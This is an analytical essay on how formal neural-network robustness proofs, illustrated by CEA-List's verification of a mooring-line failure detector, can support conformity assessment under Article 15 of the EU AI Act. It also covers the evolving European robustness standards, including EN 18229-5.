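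## What a robustness proof contributes to a conformity assessment

Airbus could plan its certification approach around an aviation standard. A provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act has no comparable standard for robustness yet, so it must work out for itself how a particular proof helps show that its system meets Article 15. CEA-List's work for the energy engineering company Technip Energies is a useful example, because much of the argument for conformity has to be made separately from the proof.

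### The mooring-line detector

Mooring lines hold floating offshore platforms in position, and the crew needs to know quickly if a line breaks. The usual detection method relies on sensors attached to the mooring equipment, which can fail over time and are expensive to replace. *An AI-Based Detection System for Mooring Line Failure* describes an alternative that uses only the vessel's satellite positioning data. Taking the vessel's position and mass into account, a neural network checks for shifts in the period of the vessel's slow movements and in its average heading. It needs no information about the weather or the sea. The design that CEA-List verified may have differed in detail.

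According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, Technip Energies wanted assurance that neural networks would work correctly, cope with imprecise sensor data and resist cyberattacks. Terrier reported that CEA proved in which conditions the detector met its specification, and he called these conditions its safe operating domain. He said CEA also proved that the detector was robust to realistic disturbances of its input data. Lemesle and colleagues confirm that PyRAT verified formal safety properties for this application.

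Neither Terrier nor CEA-List gave any figures, such as the size of the network, the number of properties, the amount of noise or the share of cases that PyRAT left undecided. The case is good evidence that the method can work on a real industrial network, but outsiders can't judge how strong the guarantee is.

The AI Act might not classify this detector as high-risk, depending on its intended purpose and the product laws that apply to it. If it were high-risk, the provider would have to build its robustness evidence in roughly six steps.

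### From Article 15 to the technical file

The legislator worded Article 15 broadly, so the provider has to turn it into something an engineer can check, and may be tempted to choose an interpretation that suits its tools. A proof that small position errors never change the detector's decision would be relevant. The detector's behaviour when the satellite signal disappears would also be relevant, and a proof about small errors does not cover it.

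The next step is the risk analysis, for which Article 9 makes the provider responsible. A missed break is probably worse than a false alarm, although a crew that hears too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Terrier described CEA's work on a repository of AI-specific risks for engineers to use in this analysis. Omissions are hard to repair later, because if nobody considers that two lines might break together, nobody will write a property about it, and the verification will succeed anyway. The draft European standard for this step, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

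The provider and its customer's engineers then define the operational design domain, which Terrier considered key to formalising what an AI system should do. For the detector, it might consist of ranges for the vessel's position and mass. The domain can be too narrow from the start, or conditions can change later. For example, a platform that takes on heavy equipment may leave its domain even though the network hasn't changed. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods requires data from actual use to be collected regularly, so that the provider can check whether the validated domain still fits. A provider that relies on a proof needs the same monitoring, since the proof guarantees nothing outside the domain.

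Providers can most easily make a system look more robust than it is through their choice of perturbations and tolerance. Suppose that position errors of up to two metres occur at sea, but PyRAT can prove stability only up to one metre. A provider that sets its tolerance after seeing this result could report a successful proof for one metre. The ISO/IEC draft makes this harder by requiring providers to set thresholds at the outset or, failing that, during design and development. It also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations. An assessor could reasonably ask when the provider chose its tolerance.

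Verification engineers then run the proof or the tests. Their tool may time out or contain a bug, or they may check a different version of the network from the one on sale. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, by Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, proposed starting with formal evaluation and moving to sophisticated adversarial attacks where a proof isn't feasible. Two of its four authors work at CEA, so even researchers who build verification tools do not expect a proof for every system.

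Finally, the provider writes the technical documentation. Under internal control the provider also judges the result, while in other cases a notified body does. "Formally verified" means little on its own, so a useful file would identify the exact network, the set of inputs, the property, the tool and its settings, and any undecided cases. The public accounts of the mooring project don't include this detail, though CEA-List may well have given it to Technip Energies.

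### What the proof would add and leave out

For a system like the mooring detector, a completed proof would add two things to an Article 15 file:

- It would cover every input in the stated set, whether noise or an attacker had altered it.
- It would give the provider a justified place to draw the system's operating limits. Recital 75 of the Act suggests that a system could safely interrupt its operation outside predetermined boundaries, and a verified domain can supply them.

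If the attempt failed and produced a counterexample, the engineers would still have an exact case to correct or exclude.

The proof would leave out at least as much:

- **Accuracy.** A detector that never raises an alarm is perfectly stable.
- **Faults elsewhere in the system**, such as a broken receiver or alarm display, and the backup plans for dealing with them.
- **Later versions of the network.** Retraining produces a new network, which needs a new proof.
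- **Other attacks**, such as the poisoning of training data.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. Under robustness and safety, it lists stress tests, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, backup components, adversarial testing by a "red team", handover to a human and calibration of confidence scores. The list does not include formal proof, but it is not meant to be exhaustive. A stability proof could strengthen the stress tests and red-team testing, but the provider would need separate evidence for the other five checks.

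Spain's AI supervisory agency is more open to proofs. In its non-binding guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) lets providers use statistical, formal or empirical methods and expects most to combine them. But one of its examples uses "formal" loosely. To check a system that detects false complaints, the provider builds a function from word frequencies and compares its output with the system's on a sample of complaints. AESIA calls this an incomplete formal method, although it proves nothing about complaints outside the sample. An assessor who sees "formal method" in a file should find out whether it refers to a proof or to a comparison on a sample.

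### Scale, specifications and hardware

Terrier was frank about the limits of formal methods. He questioned whether they would scale up to the AI applications that need them.

The tools have improved since then. By 2025 PyRAT supported recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, and its developers entered every benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). But PyRAT may not be able to prove anything useful about a large model, even if it supports the model's architecture. Its developers promise a definite answer for any ReLU network "given enough time", which an industrial project may not have. In its latest scientific report, CEA-List (2026) still describes neural-network verification as "un défi à relever", a challenge to be met.

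When specifications are missing, even a successful proof has limited meaning. For example, if a network misclassifies the original input, a stability proof shows that it misclassifies all the neighbouring inputs too.

Terrier introduced the problems of deployment under the heading "starting from scratch!" Engineers often compress a network to fit a small device, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. The compressed network computes a slightly different function, so the original proof doesn't automatically apply. Suppose a proof shows that a network's output never falls below 0.52, and the system needs at least 0.5. If compression lowers the output by 0.03 for some inputs, the guarantee may no longer hold. Terrier also listed the effects of specialised calculation libraries, parallel processing and hardware faults.

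One solution is to verify the compressed network itself. Lemesle and colleagues did this with networks that use 8-bit integers, which avoid the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic in most calculations. But CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* lists adapting PyRAT to embedded networks of this kind as a future plan, so its support for them may still be limited.

AESIA recommends checking robustness on hardware that exactly matches the final environment. ISO/IEC suggests statistical tests to check whether the system still meets the earlier thresholds after a change of arithmetic or software. This advice is practical, but it leaves the provider with a proof about the original network and only test results for the deployed version, and the file should make that clear.

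### CVs, credit files and language models

A mooring detector's inputs are physical quantities with known ranges and measurement errors. Many high-risk uses in Annex III have no such inputs.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on the requirements for a hiring system. Such a system extracts information from CVs, converts it into vectors (lists of numbers), scores each candidate against the job description and produces a shortlist. CVs vary in layout, wording and visual elements, so it is unclear what counts as a small change to one. Replacing a single word might leave the meaning intact or turn "led the team" into "left the team". A verifier can set a limit on how far the vectors move, but nearby vectors may not correspond to CVs a recruiter would consider equivalent.

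AESIA's example of false complaints has the same problem. The provider creates test cases by randomly changing 5% of the words in each complaint. This is easy, but some of those changes should alter the result, so a different output isn't always a failure. For its other example, a system that recommends employees for promotion, AESIA concluded that no suitable formal method was available and chose statistical and empirical methods.

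Language models add a commercial obstacle. PyRAT needs a network's weights, but a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's closed model usually cannot see them. Without the weights, the company cannot produce a proof, no matter how good the verifier is. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company is still responsible for complying with the Act, even though it may lack the technical information to demonstrate compliance.

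A credit-scoring system can't be required to give stable decisions for every applicant, even though its many numerical inputs make it look like an easier case. Any system that accepts some applicants and refuses others has a borderline, and close to it a tiny change in income can rightly change the decision. A provider could try to prove other properties, for example that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. It could also prove that certain details never affect the decision, but it would first have to decide which details should be irrelevant, which is a matter for lending policy and discrimination law.

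### Whether general standards can say enough

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness has no useful meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). For example, a filter that selects videos for children should above all block harmful ones, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. False alarms may be acceptable in a shoplifting detector as long as it catches most thieves.

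Two studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers subjected a kidney-cancer network to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the drop in the same statistic, but the first was testing resistance to attack and the second was testing performance on a different patient population. A stability proof would be relevant to the kidney-cancer network. It would be of little use for the tuberculosis network, because nobody can express the difference between two patient populations as a small change in pixel values.

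Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose that general standards set principles and vocabulary, while standards for each domain list the relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. They also want the European standards bodies to maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute.

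The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would need many more experts. Commission officials have blamed the existing delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Providers' contributions to the repository would also be only informative, so following them would bring no presumption of conformity.

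Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, agree that a general standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They still defend general standards as a shared framework of test methods and documents, to which "sectoral profiles" would add the thresholds. A hospital system and a railway system could then undergo the same kinds of test with different pass marks. Laboratories could reuse their tools, and assessors would not have to interpret a different style of evidence from each provider.

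They also want providers to build an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence and states the remaining risk. A proof fits well into an assurance case as evidence for one precise claim.

Both papers therefore propose layered standards and differ mainly over how useful a general standard is before the sector layer exists. Bisconti and Galisai have the better argument about evidence. A general rule could improve files in any sector by requiring every provider to state the inputs, property and tolerance before verification and to report undecided cases afterwards. Tamponi and colleagues are right, however, that a provider following only a general standard could still choose a convenient noise level.

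Terrier's use of an operational design domain specifies much of what a single physical system must be robust to. It helps less in deciding which behaviour must be robust, because the provider must still judge whether missed breaks or false alarms matter more. The provider must also set the domain's boundaries. Terrier's approach should work best in industries such as aviation, where engineers and authorities are used to arguing about operating conditions. In other industries, a sector profile with a minimum domain and minimum noise levels would stop providers from tailoring both to what they can prove.

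### The European robustness standard in late 2026

At the end of 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft, prEN 18229-2. A comment period on the draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). ETUC reported that the formal enquiry should begin on 11 February.

By the summer the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list of major projects from July, gives the first three parts of the series as logging, transparency and human oversight, with no part on robustness. On 4 August the German standards body, DIN, opened separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the robustness standard as Part 5, with the planned number EN 18229-5. DIN lists no draft of it. The part on logging had already gone out for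 enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The old number can mislead. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract beneath it is about transparency.

No text of Part 5 is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will require, permit or omit formal verification. StandICT.eu describes the sister standard on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". If Part 5 takes the same approach, it will probably leave thresholds to providers or to later sector standards.

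It is also unclear how EN 18229-5 will relate to the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Europe had adopted the overview in Part 1 but not the standard on formal methods in Part 2. EN 18229-5 could refer to the series for methods but could not rely on it alone, because the series covers only neural networks. Within JTC 21, the engineering working group follows ISO/IEC 24029-3, while the working group on foundational and societal aspects is responsible for EN 18229-5. A CEA-List expert who wanted EN 18229-5 to recognise proofs would have to make the case in the second group.

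The timetable for EN 18229-5 is tight. Its enquiry would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the standard to give a presumption of conformity by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. This assumes the same pace as EN 18286, the quality management standard, whose enquiry closed on 22 January 2026 and whose reference took effect in the Official Journal nearly nine months later.
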